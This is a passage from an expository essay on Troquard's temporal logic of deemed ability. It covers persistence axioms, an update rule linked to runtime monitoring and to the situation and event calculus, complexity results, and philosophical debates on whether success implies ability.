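The second of these means that if q has held ever since p, then at every instant in between, q held and had held ever since p. In both the preprint and the journal version of Troquard, the last S is misprinted as U. The printed version is false in linear time. If we put ⊤ for q, it implies Pp → Fp, so whatever has happened will happen again. A record of more than one day could then never end, because its last day would have a past but no future. Finger and Gabbay give the correct pair, as do Goranko and Rumberg (2024) in *Burgess-Xu Axiomatic System for Since and Until and Some Extensions*. Troquard's argument does not depend on the misprint.

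### Why completeness carries over

Finger and Gabbay prove that if the original logic is complete and the temporal logic is complete for some class of linear timelines, then the combination is complete for that class too. They do this by taking any sentence that the combined axioms cannot refute and building a model in which it is true.

Replacing each static part of the sentence, such as CONF_σ1 φ, with a plain letter would lose the connections between those parts. The result would be a sentence of ordinary temporal logic, and the completeness of temporal logic would provide a timeline for it, but the original sentence might still be unsatisfiable. For example, F(CONF_σ1 φ ∧ ¬CAN_σ1 φ) would become F(a ∧ ¬b), which is satisfiable, even though the static logic rules out the original.

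Finger and Gabbay therefore list the static parts of the sentence and their negations, and find every combination of these that the static logic can refute. For each such combination, they add a clause stating that it never occurs in the past, present or future. In the example, the clause is that a ∧ ¬b never occurs. These clauses are already theorems of the combined logic, so adding them cannot make a consistent sentence inconsistent.

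Given these clauses, the completeness of temporal logic provides a timeline on which every instant has a consistent set of static sentences. The completeness of the static logic then provides a static model for each set. Attaching each static model to its instant produces the model required for the proof.

The same strategy shows that the combination is decidable if both components are. The procedure has to test every combination of static parts, so the computation it needs may grow exponentially with the length of the sentence. Finger and Gabbay also prove that the combination adds no theorems to the original language, so putting the static logic on a timeline does not change what it implies about a single moment.

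The proof relies on linear time because the added clauses cover the past, present and future, which together include every instant on a line. On a tree, a moment on another branch is in neither the past nor the future of the present moment. Finger and Weiss remove the restriction to linear time in *The Unrestricted Combination of Temporal Logic Systems*. Their clauses cover only the instants that the temporal operators in the sentence can reach, going backwards and forwards as many times as the operators are nested. Completeness then carries over for any flow of time, including branching time.

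### What the method cannot express

In Finger and Gabbay's method, temporal operators can apply to CAN but cannot appear inside it. F CAN_σ1 φ is a sentence, meaning that σ1 will at some later time count as able to bring about φ. But CAN_σ1 Fφ, "σ1 counts as able to bring it about that φ is eventually true", is not a sentence. The models also give it no meaning, because whatever appears inside CAN must be true or false at the states of a single snapshot, and those states have no past or future of their own.

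This matters for the bookshop because most orders concern the future. A client who pays today wants a seller that can make a copy arrive by Saturday. The modeller can introduce a basic sentence intended to mean "a copy will arrive by Saturday" and put it inside CAN, but the logic does not connect it to "a copy arrives". If Saturday passes without a delivery, the modeller has to add separately that the basic sentence was false.

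Troquard mentions abilities over temporal sentences as a possible extension, such as being able to bring it about that φ eventually holds and ψ holds after that. He cites *Combining Temporal Logic Systems* (Finger and Gabbay 1996), which compares four methods of combining one temporal logic with another. Finger and Weiss also study a combination in which the operators of two logics can be nested freely. But their results are for operators that behave like a box, and CAN does not, because it may be true of φ and of ψ without being true of their conjunction. A logic with temporal operators inside CAN would therefore need its own models and its own completeness proof.

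### Three axioms for persistence

So far, nothing connects the abilities on one day with those on another. In the combined logic, σ1 may count as able on Monday, not on Tuesday, and again on Wednesday, without any evidence on any of these days. Troquard adds three axioms, one for each remaining principle:

- Lasting ability: CAN_G φ → (CAN_G φ W DISC_G φ)
- Lasting inability: ¬CAN_G φ → (¬CAN_G φ W CONF_G φ)
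- Origin: CAN_G φ → (CONF_G φ ∨ (CAN_G φ S CONF_G φ))

Suppose the repository's record runs from Monday to Saturday. σ2 joins on Monday, delivers a copy on Tuesday, and apologises on Friday for an order it can't fill. The manager counts the delivery as a confirmation and the apology as a disconfirmation. In the table, CAN, CONF and DISC all concern σ2 and the delivery of a copy.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat |
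|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONF | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| DISC | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| CAN | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| CAN W DISC | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| ¬CAN W CONF | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| CAN S CONF | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three axioms hold on every day. On Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, when CAN is true, CAN W DISC is also true. On the other three days, ¬CAN W CONF is true. CAN S CONF is true on Wednesday and Thursday, and there is a confirmation on Tuesday itself. CAN S CONF is also true on Friday, although σ2 no longer counts as able, because strict "since" excludes the present day.

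**Lasting ability.** The matching condition on models is that if CAN_G φ is true at t, then either CAN_G φ is true at every later instant, or DISC_G φ is true at some later instant and CAN_G φ is true at every instant strictly between t and that instant. If the manager changed Wednesday's entry for CAN to "no" without changing the evidence, Tuesday would violate this condition, because σ2 would lose its ability without a disconfirmation.

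If the axiom used U instead of W, every ability would eventually have to be disconfirmed. σ2's week would still satisfy the axiom, but no model could include a seller that delivers on Tuesday and never fails, even though Troquard calls an ability that is never disconfirmed "the best of deemed abilities".

**Lasting inability.** If CAN_G φ is false at t, then either it is false at every later instant, or CONF_G φ is true at some later instant and CAN_G φ is false at every instant strictly between t and that instant. After Friday's apology, σ2 cannot regain its ability just because time has passed. Even if it restocks over the weekend, it does not count as able on Monday unless the manager treats the restocking as a confirmation.

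Replacing W with U here would have worse effects than in Lasting ability. Every seller would eventually have to receive a confirmation of every ability it lacked, including the ability to bring about a contradiction, which the core logic otherwise neither requires nor excludes. On the last day of a record, when no later confirmation is possible, every seller would have to count as able to do everything. With U in both axioms, no record could have a last day, because CAN_G φ would be either true or false on that day and either value would require a later event.

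On a timeline of days, Lasting inability is redundant because it follows from Confirmation and Origin. Suppose σ2 does not count as able on Monday but does on some later day, and take the first such day. By Origin, either a confirmation occurs on that day or σ2 has counted as able since an earlier one. An earlier confirmation is impossible. If it came before Monday, σ2 would have counted as able on Monday, and if it came on Monday or afterwards, σ2 would have counted as able before the first day on which it did. So the confirmation occurs on that first day, as Lasting inability requires.

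The argument relies on there being a first day on which σ2 counts as able, but in continuous time there may be no first such instant. For example, σ2 might not count as able at noon but do so at every instant afterwards, with a fresh confirmation at each one. Origin permits this, but Lasting inability rules it out, because every confirmation after noon comes later than some instant at which σ2 already counts as able. This case does not arise in a record with separate entries.

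Under the **Origin** axiom, if CAN_G φ is true at t, then either CONF_G φ is true at t, or CONF_G φ was true at some earlier instant and CAN_G φ was true at every instant strictly between that one and t. The first alternative is necessary for days like Tuesday, when σ2's ability begins, because the second, CAN S CONF, requires a confirmation before Tuesday and is therefore false that day.

A weak "since" is true if φ has held ever since ψ, or if φ has always held. If the axiom used weak "since", σ2 could count as able on Monday with no evidence, because the record has no earlier days and "σ2 has always counted as able" would be trivially true. The ability would then persist until a disconfirmation occurred. The manager could enter σ2 as able to supply a Gutenberg Bible without violating any axiom. Troquard uses the ordinary "since" to rule out such abilities without evidence.

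This choice makes inability the default. A seller that has never had an order and a seller that failed yesterday both count as unable, although the evidence about them is very different. No axiom requires an inability to begin with a disconfirmation. A manager can separate the two cases with the temporal operators. The formula ¬DISC_G φ ∧ H¬DISC_G φ is true for a seller that nothing has ever disconfirmed and false for one that failed yesterday.

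The default also affects records that begin after a seller has started trading. σ1 may have sold books for twenty years, but if the record begins on Monday with no confirmation, σ1 does not count as able on Monday. A manager who trusts established sellers can make that trust an explicit event in the record by entering a confirmation on the first day, for instance by counting registration as one.

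### No ability without a confirmation

Troquard derives from these axioms that, in any model of deemed ability (one that satisfies all the conditions above), CAN_G φ is true at some instant if and only if CONF_G φ is true at some instant.

If CAN_G φ is true at an instant t, then by Origin, CONF_G φ is true at t or at some earlier instant. Conversely, if CONF_G φ is true at t, then by Confirmation, CAN_G φ is also true at t.

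The proof gives slightly more than Troquard's statement, because it shows that the confirmation never comes later than the ability. It also works on a timeline without a beginning, where one might imagine an ability that has existed forever. Ordinary "since" requires the confirmation to have occurred at some instant, however long ago.

This result makes it easier to rule out unwanted abilities. For example, a modeller can add the axiom ¬CONF_G ⊥ so that no situation ever confirms an ability to bring about a contradiction. ¬CAN_G ⊥ is then also true at every instant, so the modeller does not need a second axiom about CAN.

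### Soundness without completeness

Troquard proves that the full logic is sound, meaning that every theorem is true at every instant of every model of deemed ability. The truth condition of each persistence axiom, written out, is exactly the matching condition on models, so the axiom is true wherever that condition holds. The theorems of the combined logic are also true in these models, because every model of deemed ability is a model of the combined logic.

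He does not prove that the full logic is complete. Finger and Gabbay's theorem covers the static logic combined with time, but not the persistence axioms. Each of these axioms is an infinite family, with one instance for every group and every sentence φ. The theorem establishes only weak completeness, which concerns one sentence at a time, and not strong completeness, which also concerns infinite sets of sentences. A completeness proof for deemed ability would therefore need a further argument.

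Soundness matters more to a modeller than completeness. It guarantees that if the manager derives from the axioms that σ2 no longer counts as able, that conclusion is true in every model that fits the premises. But if the manager fails to derive that σ1 still counts as able, that conclusion may still follow from the premises. To show that it doesn't, the manager has to construct a model of deemed ability in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

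### What a line leaves out

Troquard assumes that time is linear, which suits a trace. Even without a trace, this assumption would not affect judgments about who is able at present. Those judgments depend on the evidence up to now, and each moment in a tree has only one past, so they would be the same whichever branch events then follow.

When planning, a manager who has to choose a seller on Tuesday may care less about what will happen than about what might. In linear time, F DISC_σ1 φ means that a disconfirmation of σ1's ability will occur, and we cannot express that it might occur but need not. The Ockhamist logic of branching time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, expresses possibility with an operator ◇. ◇φ is true at a moment, relative to one history, if φ is true at that moment relative to some history passing through it. ◇F DISC_σ1 φ would then mean that a disconfirmation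 of σ1's ability occurs in at least one possible future.

A tree could also represent tests that nobody carried out. Even if no client ever orders from σ4, the modeller could include a history in which a client orders and σ4 delivers. The modeller cannot tell from the record whether that history belongs in the tree, and would need other information about σ4.

One could adapt the persistence axioms to a tree by requiring each condition about the future to hold along every history. σ2 might then count as able on Tuesday, lose the ability on a branch where σ3 closes and σ2 has to apologise, and keep it on a branch where σ3 stays open.

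## Computing current abilities from a record of events

A manager who asks today whether σ1 counts as able has only the evidence so far to go on. Two of the three persistence axioms are awkward for this purpose because they concern the future. Whether "CAN W DISC" is true on Tuesday depends on what happens from Wednesday onwards. But the principles imply a condition that concerns only the present and the past:

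CAN_G φ ↔ CONF_G φ ∨ (¬DISC_G φ ∧ (¬DISC_G φ S CONF_G φ))

That is, G counts as able now if something confirms the ability now, or if something confirmed it earlier and nothing has disconfirmed it since, up to and including now. Troquard doesn't write down this formula, but it holds on every linear timeline, and the proof needs only four of his five principles. The proof can leave out G and φ because they stay the same throughout.

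**From left to right.** Suppose CAN is true at an instant t. If CONF is true at t, the right-hand side is true. Otherwise, by Origin, CONF was true at some earlier instant s, and CAN was true at every instant between s and t. By Disconfirmation, DISC is false wherever CAN is true, so it is false at all of those instants and at t. The second half of the right-hand side is therefore true.

**For the right-to-left direction**, suppose first that CONF is true at t. Then CAN is true at t by Confirmation. Suppose instead that CONF was true at an earlier instant s, and that DISC has been false at every instant after s up to and including t. By Confirmation, CAN was true at s. By Lasting ability, either CAN is true at every instant after s, which includes t, or DISC is true at some instant r after s and CAN is true everywhere between s and r. In the second case, r must come after t, because DISC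 is false after s up to and including t. So t lies between s and r, and CAN is true at t.

Two managers who enter the same confirmations and disconfirmations will therefore always agree about who is able.

### One step at a time

Most records consist of separate entries, each with a next one and, except for the first, a previous one. On such a timeline the formula becomes simpler. Suppose "¬DISC S CONF" is true at t. Then there was a confirmation either one step ago or before that. If it was before that, there was no disconfirmation one step ago, and "¬DISC S CONF" was already true then. By the formula, these are exactly the two ways of counting as able one step ago. So "¬DISC S CONF" is true at t if and only if CAN was true at t − 1, which gives an update rule:

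- At the first instant, CAN is true if and only if CONF is true.
- At every later instant, CAN(t) ↔ CONF(t) ∨ (CAN(t − 1) ∧ ¬DISC(t)).

Suppose a record has eight entries, numbered from 0 to 7. σ1 delivers a copy at entries 1, 3 and 6 and fails to deliver at entry 4. The manager counts each delivery as a confirmation and the failure as a disconfirmation.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
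| CONF | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| DISC | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| ¬DISC S CONF | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| CAN | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

The third row is the fourth row shifted one place to the right. At 4, "¬DISC S CONF" is still true because strict "since" excludes the present, but the failure at 4 makes CAN false. At 5 there is no new evidence, so σ1 remains unable.

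If the manager deleted the confirmation at 3, every entry in the last row would stay the same. The failure at 4 would have had the same effect after fifty deliveries as after two, because the rule does not depend on the number of earlier deliveries.

The clause about the first instant is essential. Suppose time had no beginning and the record contained no evidence. "Always able" would satisfy the update clause, because G was able one step ago and nothing has disconfirmed it. "Never able" would satisfy it too, but only "never able" satisfies Origin, so on this timeline the formula with "since" is stronger than the update clause.

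If time has a first instant, the rule also works in the other direction. When CAN is calculated by the rule from any record of separate entries, all five principles hold, provided no entry both confirms and disconfirms the same ability. In particular, CAN can change from "yes" to "no" only at a disconfirmation, and from "no" to "yes" only at a confirmation. The second fact is Lasting inability, which the proof above did not use.

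### Time without a next instant

Continuous time has no "one step ago", so the update rule has no meaning there, but the formula with "since" still holds. Lasting inability is also no longer redundant, as we saw earlier with the seller who has a fresh confirmation at every instant after noon.

The formula determines the value of CAN without using the Lasting inability axiom, so adding the axiom cannot change who counts as able. It can only exclude patterns of evidence in which an inability ends without a first confirmation.

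Lasting ability excludes a similar pattern, which a manager could easily record by accident. Suppose σ3 sells a book at eleven, and the manager treats "σ3 is closed" as disconfirming its ability. If σ3 is open at noon and closed at every instant after noon, it counts as able at noon and unable at every later instant, but there is no first disconfirmation. No model of deemed ability fits this record. The manager can fix it by counting σ3 as closed at noon, or by treating the announcement of the closure as the disconfirmation. A log with separate entries needs neither fix, because some entry will be the first in which σ3 is closed.

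### One bit for each ability

To apply the update rule, the manager needs to store only one bit for each group and goal, 1 for "able" and 0 for "not able". All bits start at 0. A confirmation sets the bit to 1, a disconfirmation sets it to 0, and any other entry leaves it unchanged. The manager never has to reread old entries, so the work for each piece of evidence stays the same however long the record gets.

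Since inability is the default, the manager can store just the list of groups and goals whose bit is 1. This list should be short, because there will never be any evidence for nearly all of the 1,048,575 nonempty groups that twenty sellers can form. Logically equivalent goals have to share a bit, so it helps to fix the wording of the goals in advance.

Software engineers use the same method to check programs while they run. In *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, Havelund and Roşu describe PathExplorer, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center. The program under test emits events, and an observer checks whether they satisfy formulas of past-time temporal logic, which has operators such as "since" but none for the future. They chose these operators because the observer can evaluate each one by looking only one step back.

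Their "since" includes the present, so the formula for deemed ability shortens to ¬DISC S CONF, and their evaluation rule for "since" is the update rule. "F1 since F2" is true at the end of a trace if F2 is true now, or if F1 is true now and "F1 since F2" was true one step earlier. Their interval operator, [F1, F2), is true if F1 was true at some point and F2 has not been true from then until now. Their example is a web server that someone rebooted recently and that has not been down since. The formula [CONF, DISC) has the same value as CAN, except where one entry both confirms and disconfirms the ability, which the axioms rule out.

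Havelund and Roşu's algorithm generates a monitoring program from any formula of this kind. The program's running time is proportional to the length of the trace times the size of the formula, and after optimisation it stores one bit for each temporal operator. They note that evaluating the basic sentences is the most computationally demanding part of the program. The same is probably true in the bookshop, where updating a bit is trivial but someone has to decide whether a seller's message amounts to an apology.

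A monitor can also enforce rules about abilities. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (Roşu 2012) defines a safety property as one that can never be satisfied once it has been violated. It proves that the safety properties are exactly those of the form "always P", where P concerns only the trace up to that point. One example is the rule that a system takes commands from a user only if the user has logged in and has not logged out since. "Order only from sellers that count as able" has the same form once CAN is replaced by the formula, so a monitor can detect a forbidden order as soon as someone places it. "σ1 will eventually deliver" is not a safety property, because a delivery could still come after any finite record.

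The stored bit is reliable only if the entries arrive in the right order. Suppose the manager learns at 7 that the failure recorded at 4 came before the delivery recorded at 3. Then σ1 counted as able at 5 after all, but the manager cannot tell this from the bits alone. Cervesato, Montanari and Provetti (1993) studied this problem in the event calculus, a formalism for reasoning about events and their effects. They point out that when the order of events is only partly known, new information about it can cancel earlier conclusions. A manager who expects late reports should therefore keep the dated entries as well as the bits.

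### The same rule in theories of action

Researchers in artificial intelligence faced the problem of persistence long before anyone applied it to deemed ability. John McCarthy's situation calculus describes a changing world by sequences of actions. Each sequence leads to a situation, and a fact that may differ between situations is called a fluent. An axiom might state that moving a block to the table leaves the block beneath it clear. But the modeller also has to state that moving the block does not change its colour, and do the same for every other action and every fluent that action does not change. This is called the frame problem. *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) estimates that A actions and F fluents may require about 2 × A × F of these extra axioms, which would be 10,000 for 100 actions and 50 fluents.

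Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered what his subtitle calls "a simple solution (sometimes)". It uses one successor-state axiom for each fluent, together with one axiom for the preconditions of each action, which makes 150 in the example. Leaving out the names of objects, a successor-state axiom has the form

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. The condition γ⁺ covers every way a can make F true, and γ⁻ covers every way a can make F false. Using confirmation as γ⁺ and disconfirmation as γ⁻ gives the update rule for CAN.

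Reiter's axioms depend on the assumption that γ⁺ and γ⁻ are complete. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* gives the example of a wall that changes colour if and only if someone paints or wallpapers it. That assumption would be false if, for instance, the wall faded in the sun. The corresponding assumption about deemed ability cannot be false in this way, because "counts as able" is a status in the manager's system, and the manager decides what changes it. But the status may differ from what the seller can actually do. When σ3 closed, σ2 could no longer deliver, yet σ2 would have kept any deemed ability until it apologised.

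Reiter's method would not automatically have done better here. Soutchanski says one of its simplifying assumptions is that there are no hidden indirect effects, so the modeller would have had to write in advance that σ3's closure also prevents σ2 from delivering. This would have required knowing where σ2 got its books.

Reiter's method also requires the modeller to ensure that no action makes a fluent both true and false. In the logic of deemed ability, the corresponding condition follows from Confirmation and Disconfirmation. Reiter's initial situation may contain any facts the modeller chooses, whereas a seller counts as able at the first instant of a record only if something confirms the ability at that instant.

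Kowalski and Sergot designed the event calculus around events, whereas the situation calculus deals with global states. Kowalski says the event calculus was intended mainly for representing database updates and discourse, with examples such as "Bob gives Book1 to John". It is based on linear time, as Thielscher points out in *A Unifying Action Calculus*, and so is Troquard's logic. In the situation calculus, situations form a tree, which suits questions about actions that nobody has taken.

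*The Situation Calculus and Event Calculus Compared* (Kowalski and Sadri, 1994) uses a simplified event calculus with a single core axiom, under which a property holds at a time if some earlier event initiated it and no event in between terminated it. If confirmations initiate an ability and disconfirmations terminate it, this condition is exactly ¬DISC S CONF with strict "since". The event calculus therefore gives the third row of the eight-entry table for σ1. In that row the ability holds at 2, 3, 4 and 7, always one step later than in the row for CAN.

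Kowalski and Sadri delay an event's effect so that its preconditions still hold when it occurs. For example, Bob must possess the book when he gives it away, even though giving it away ends his possession. Troquard's timing is safer for the bookshop because a manager who checks the list at the moment σ1 fails should find that σ1 no longer counts as able, whereas the event calculus would still include it.

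Kowalski and Sadri also prove that, given some shared background axioms, their event calculus implies their situation calculus. The converse requires an axiom of induction, which lets us prove something about every situation by starting from the initial one and going forward one action at a time. The formula with "since" and the update clause are related in the same way. The formula implies the clause on any timeline of separate entries, but the clause implies the formula only if we can work forwards from a first instant. Otherwise, an ability might have existed forever without any evidence, as in the example without a beginning.

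### When the record has gaps

The monitor must classify every entry as containing evidence or not, and in practice it defaults to "no" when the record doesn't indicate any. The event calculus has the same default when it runs as a logic program, where an event that would end a condition is treated as not having occurred if the program can't find one. The axioms of deemed ability do not include this assumption, so "σ1 delivered at 1" alone does not imply that σ1 counts as able at 2, because there might have been a disconfirmation at 2.

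Suppose entry 4 in the table is missing. σ1 still counts as able at 7, whatever happened at 4, because it delivered at 6 and nothing at 7 disconfirms the ability. But we can't tell whether it counted as able at 5. To answer such questions in general, we need a procedure for deciding satisfiability, because a conclusion follows from an incomplete record if and only if no model makes the record true and the conclusion false.

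For temporal logic with U and S but no operators for ability, this problem is PSPACE-complete. This means an algorithm can solve it in polynomial space, and it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial space. *Combining Spatial and Temporal Logics* gives this result for the class of all linear orders, for finite linear orders, and for the natural numbers, the integers, the rationals and the reals. *The Complexity of Temporal Logic over the Reals* also gives it for the reals. *The complexity of linear-time temporal logic over the class of ordinals* (Demri and Rabinovich, 2010) proves it for the ordinals, which are timelines where every non-empty set of instants has a first member. *Automata and temporal logic over arbitrary linear time* (2011) uses a method that also handles additional operators called the Stavi connectives, but it may need doubly exponential memory.

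According to *Combining Spatial and Temporal Logics* (2011), satisfiability is NP-complete for a simpler temporal language without U and S, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, though finding one may take a long time. The persistence axioms cannot be expressed in that language because they need W and S.

Finger and Gabbay showed that adding time to a logic preserves decidability, but their result does not cover the persistence axioms. Troquard gives no decidability result for the full logic and leaves algorithms to future work. For the core logic, however, we can reduce the problem to temporal logic with only U and S.

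Any sentence of the core logic can be converted into one that contains only plain letters and temporal operators. For each group and goal in the sentence, the conversion replaces CAN, CONF and DISC with three plain letters, using the same letters for logically equivalent goals. It then adds clauses stating that the five principles hold for these letters at every past, present and future instant.

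If the original sentence is true in some model of deemed ability, the new one is satisfiable, because the added clauses hold in every such model. Conversely, suppose the new sentence is satisfiable. The timeline that satisfies it determines whether CAN, CONF and DISC are true at each instant for the groups and goals in the sentence. For all other groups and goals, we set CAN, CONF and DISC to false at every instant. The five principles also hold for these, because each principle concerns one group and one goal at a time. We then give every instant a static model with enough states to distinguish any two goals that are not equivalent. The result is a model of deemed ability in which the original sentence is true.

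The translation adds only a few short clauses for each group and goal. Testing whether two goals are equivalent takes at most polynomial space, using a recursive procedure like the one Troquard used for the logics of agency in 2014. So satisfiability for the core logic is also PSPACE-complete on each of the timelines for which *Combining Spatial and Temporal Logics* gives the result. The argument would have to change if the modeller added principles that connect different goals or groups, such as one that lets two sellers' separate deliveries confirm a joint ability. Setting CAN, CONF and DISC to false for everything the sentence leaves out would then no longer be safe.

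## Deciding which successes and failures count as evidence

A monitor can update a seller's ability automatically, but only after someone has decided which events confirm the ability and which disconfirm it. Troquard leaves this open in the core logic. In an application to practical philosophy, he suggests two rules:

- Success rule: E_G φ → CONF_G φ. If G brings about φ, this confirms that G is able to.
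- Failed-attempt rule: (Att_G φ ∧ ¬E_G φ) → DISC_G φ. If G tries to bring about φ and does not bring it about, this disconfirms that G is able to.

"Att_G φ" means that G tries to bring about φ, whether or not G succeeds. Troquard takes this operator from Santos, Jones and Carmo (1997), who distinguished successful from not necessarily successful action in *Action concepts for describing organised interaction*. In Troquard's version, the operator obeys only the equivalence rule. He mentions a possible axiom, E_G φ → Att_G φ, by which G tries to bring about whatever it brings about, but he doesn't use it. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, gives examples that count against this axiom. People absentmindedly scratch their noses, and cyclists on a wet road make the movements that keep them upright, without trying to do either.

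The two rules never conflict over the same group and goal, because one requires E_G φ and the other requires ¬E_G φ. Together with Confirmation, the success rule implies Elgesem's principle that doing implies being able, but here the ability lasts after the action ends. Troquard therefore compares this ability with Mele's general practical ability. The comparison fits σ3 while it is closed. If it sold a book last month and nobody has ordered from it since, it has made no failed attempt and still counts as able.

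The failed-attempt rule compares an attempt with its result at the same instant, so it can count an attempt that is still in progress as a failure. If σ1 posts a book on Monday and it arrives on Thursday, the rule records a failure on Monday, because σ1 is trying to get a copy to the client and has not yet done so. Carter, in *Exercising Abilities*, uses a distinction by the philosopher Zeno Vendler that helps identify which goals are affected. Someone who runs for half an hour is running during every part of it, but someone who runs a mile in four minutes has not run a mile in any shorter part of that time. Delivering a book is like running a mile, so the manager should enter an order as an attempt only when its outcome is known. (Troquard has a separate rule for missed deadlines.) The manager also has to decide what counts as trying, since a seller that accepts orders and ignores them might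 otherwise never fail.

### A lucky bullseye

Kenny's hopeless darts player hits the bull once in a lifetime. Under the success rule, this confirms an ability to hit the bull, and by Lasting ability the player still counts as able the next day. If the player never throws again, they count as able for the rest of the record. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern 2024) quotes another of Kenny's examples. Kenny could not spell "seize" because he never knew whether it was an exception to the "i before e" rule, so he guessed and was right half the time. The success rule would credit him with the ability to spell it after each correct guess.

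Mele would reply that the darts player did have an ability, but only a simple one, like that of someone who rolls a six. Having an intentional ability implies having a simple one, but not the reverse. Troquard accepts this reading of the success rule and says that, for all we know, the agent succeeded by accident.

Philosophers still disagree about whether success implies ability even at the time of the success. Boylan's *Abilities and Success* (2019) gives two reasons to think it does. If I hit the bullseye, even by a fluke, it seems undeniable afterward that I was able to hit it on that throw. It also sounds incoherent to say before a throw that I can't hit the bullseye but will.

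Boylan then describes a player who never misses the board but regularly hits the bottom half when aiming for the top, and the top when aiming for the bottom. Before a throw, the player knows that the dart will land in one half or the other. If success implied ability, then either the player can hit the top or the player can hit the bottom, and neither seems true. If the board were divided into a million numbered regions, the same reasoning would imply that this unskilled player can hit a particular tiny region.

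Boylan's solution depends on when we make the judgment. A person can do something if some available action would settle that they do it, and can't if every available action would settle that they don't. Otherwise, it is indeterminate whether they can. Before the throw, no available action settles where the dart will land, so "I can hit the top" is neither true nor false. Once the dart has landed there, the matter is settled, so it is true that the player was able to hit the top.

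Mandelkern defends the view that trying and succeeding implies being able. His main example is Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand dart throws. If someone asks how likely it is that Susie will be able to hit a bullseye at three o'clock, the natural answer is 0.1%. If ability required control, the answer would be zero, because we are certain that Susie has no control over where the dart goes.

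Mandelkern distinguishes the chance that Susie *can* hit the bullseye from the chance that she *will*. If there is only a 50% chance that she will throw at all, the chance of a hit falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it is still 0.1%. He uses this case to answer the suspicion that people who say 0.1% are really estimating the chance that she will hit it. In his examples, a person is always at least as likely to be able to do something as to try and succeed. We should expect this if trying and succeeding implies being able, since a statement is never more probable than what it implies.

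Mayr and Vetter (2023), in *Adaptive abilities*, set aside Mele's weak notion of simple ability. They hold that control distinguishes abilities from other dispositions, such as the disposition to blush.

Mandelkern also considers a stronger principle, that success implies ability whether or not the person tried, which corresponds to Troquard's success rule. The weaker principle, which also requires an attempt, corresponds to (Att_G φ ∧ E_G φ) → CONF_G φ. Under this rule, a seller that sends the right book by mistake does not confirm its ability, but Kenny's darts player still counts as confirming an ability, because the player was aiming at the bull.

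Much of this dispute doesn't matter to the manager because it concerns specific ability, the ability to do something on a particular occasion. Mandelkern says everyone will agree that doing something once does not show that a person can do it in general. So even if he is right about Monday's throw, that doesn't settle whether the person can make Tuesday's. In Troquard's logic, the conclusion about Tuesday depends on Lasting ability, which treats evidence of a specific ability as if it showed a general one. Boylan (2022) opens *Does success entail ability?* with a stranger who rides a great wave to the shore and may be one of the world's great surfers or a fool. A new seller's first delivery gives a manager about as little evidence of the seller's general ability.

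A success can also be evidence that an agent can do something else. In Carter's example, Paul has to clear a bar at 10 feet to join the pole-vaulting team. A rival tells him that the bar will be at 13 feet, and he clears that. The coach would have no reason to ask him to clear 10 feet as well, but the success rule confirms only that Paul can clear 13 feet.

Alan Millar, whose theory Carter is criticising, replies that some odd condition might prevent a person who can clear the higher bar from clearing the lower one. Clearing the higher bar would then only indicate the ability to clear the lower one. An indication is enough for a rule of evidence, so the modeller can add E_G ψ → CONF_G φ for selected pairs of goals. A delivery within two days then confirms that a seller can deliver within a week. But with such links, one entry may both confirm and disconfirm the same ability, for instance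 if σ1 delivers one order within two days and fails to deliver another within a week.

### A missed putt

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt to argue against the view that people are able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The golfer tried and missed, but presumably had the ability to make the putt. Under the failed-attempt rule, the golfer counts as unable from the miss until the next success.

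In J. L. Austin's version, as Vetter tells it, a gust of wind carries the ball off. Philosophers who regard abilities as dispositions compare this to masking. A fragile glass in protective packaging doesn't break when someone strikes it, but it is still fragile. Similarly, according to Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020), a cramp may stop a swimmer who still has the general ability to swim.

Troquard bases the failed-attempt rule on Kenny's view that an ability is a power to bring something about when one tries. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018) give a fuller account of Kenny's notion in *Action theories*, in which I am able to do something if I usually succeed when I try under normal conditions. I can therefore miss a putt occasionally and still have the ability, and a miss caused by the gust of wind doesn't count against it. The three also say that doing something is not evidence of ability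 in Kenny's sense, and that no logic had yet captured that sense of ability satisfactorily.

The two rules therefore rely on different notions of ability. One success is enough for Mele's simple ability, and a later failure does not show that the agent lacked it at the time of the success. Kenny's notion requires regular success, so a single success or failure is weak evidence of whether the agent has the ability.

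The rules fit best with what Jaster calls a particular ability, which holds fixed everything about the agent and the situation. An agent has it if and only if they intend to do the thing on that occasion and succeed. A gust of wind cannot mask a particular ability, because the gust is part of the situation. Jaster reports that philosophers disagree about broader kinds of specific ability. G. H. von Wright held that an agent who tries and fails lacked the ability, whereas Michael Fara thinks that an agent can have even a specific ability and still fail.

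A modeller who wants to excuse masked failures can add an exception. Let m be the sentence "something unusual interfered". The rule becomes

(Att_G φ ∧ ¬E_G φ ∧ ¬m) → DISC_G φ

Under this rule, σ1 doesn't lose its ability if the couriers go on strike. σ2's failure is harder to classify, because the manager could regard σ3's closure either as interfering with σ2's ability or as ending it. If the manager treats it as interference, σ2 still counts as able and may get the next order, which it can't fill while σ3 is closed. A manager who wants to know about σ2's general ability might accept this, but a client who needs the book by Saturday would not. The manager also has to find out about the interference, often from a seller who has a motive to blame outside events.

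Sometimes a person lacks an ability but there is no failure for the rule to count. Keith Lehrer imagined someone whose pathological aversion to small red sugar balls leaves them unable to touch one. Suppose this person ate one as a child, before the aversion developed. Under the success rule, they gained the ability to eat one then, and they will never lose it through a failed attempt because they will never try.

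The opposite error is to count a failed attempt as evidence against an ability that people can't exercise by trying. Vetter's example is the ability to play absent-mindedly with one's jewellery. Anyone who tries to do this will fail, because deliberate play is not absent-minded.

### Ability as a success rate

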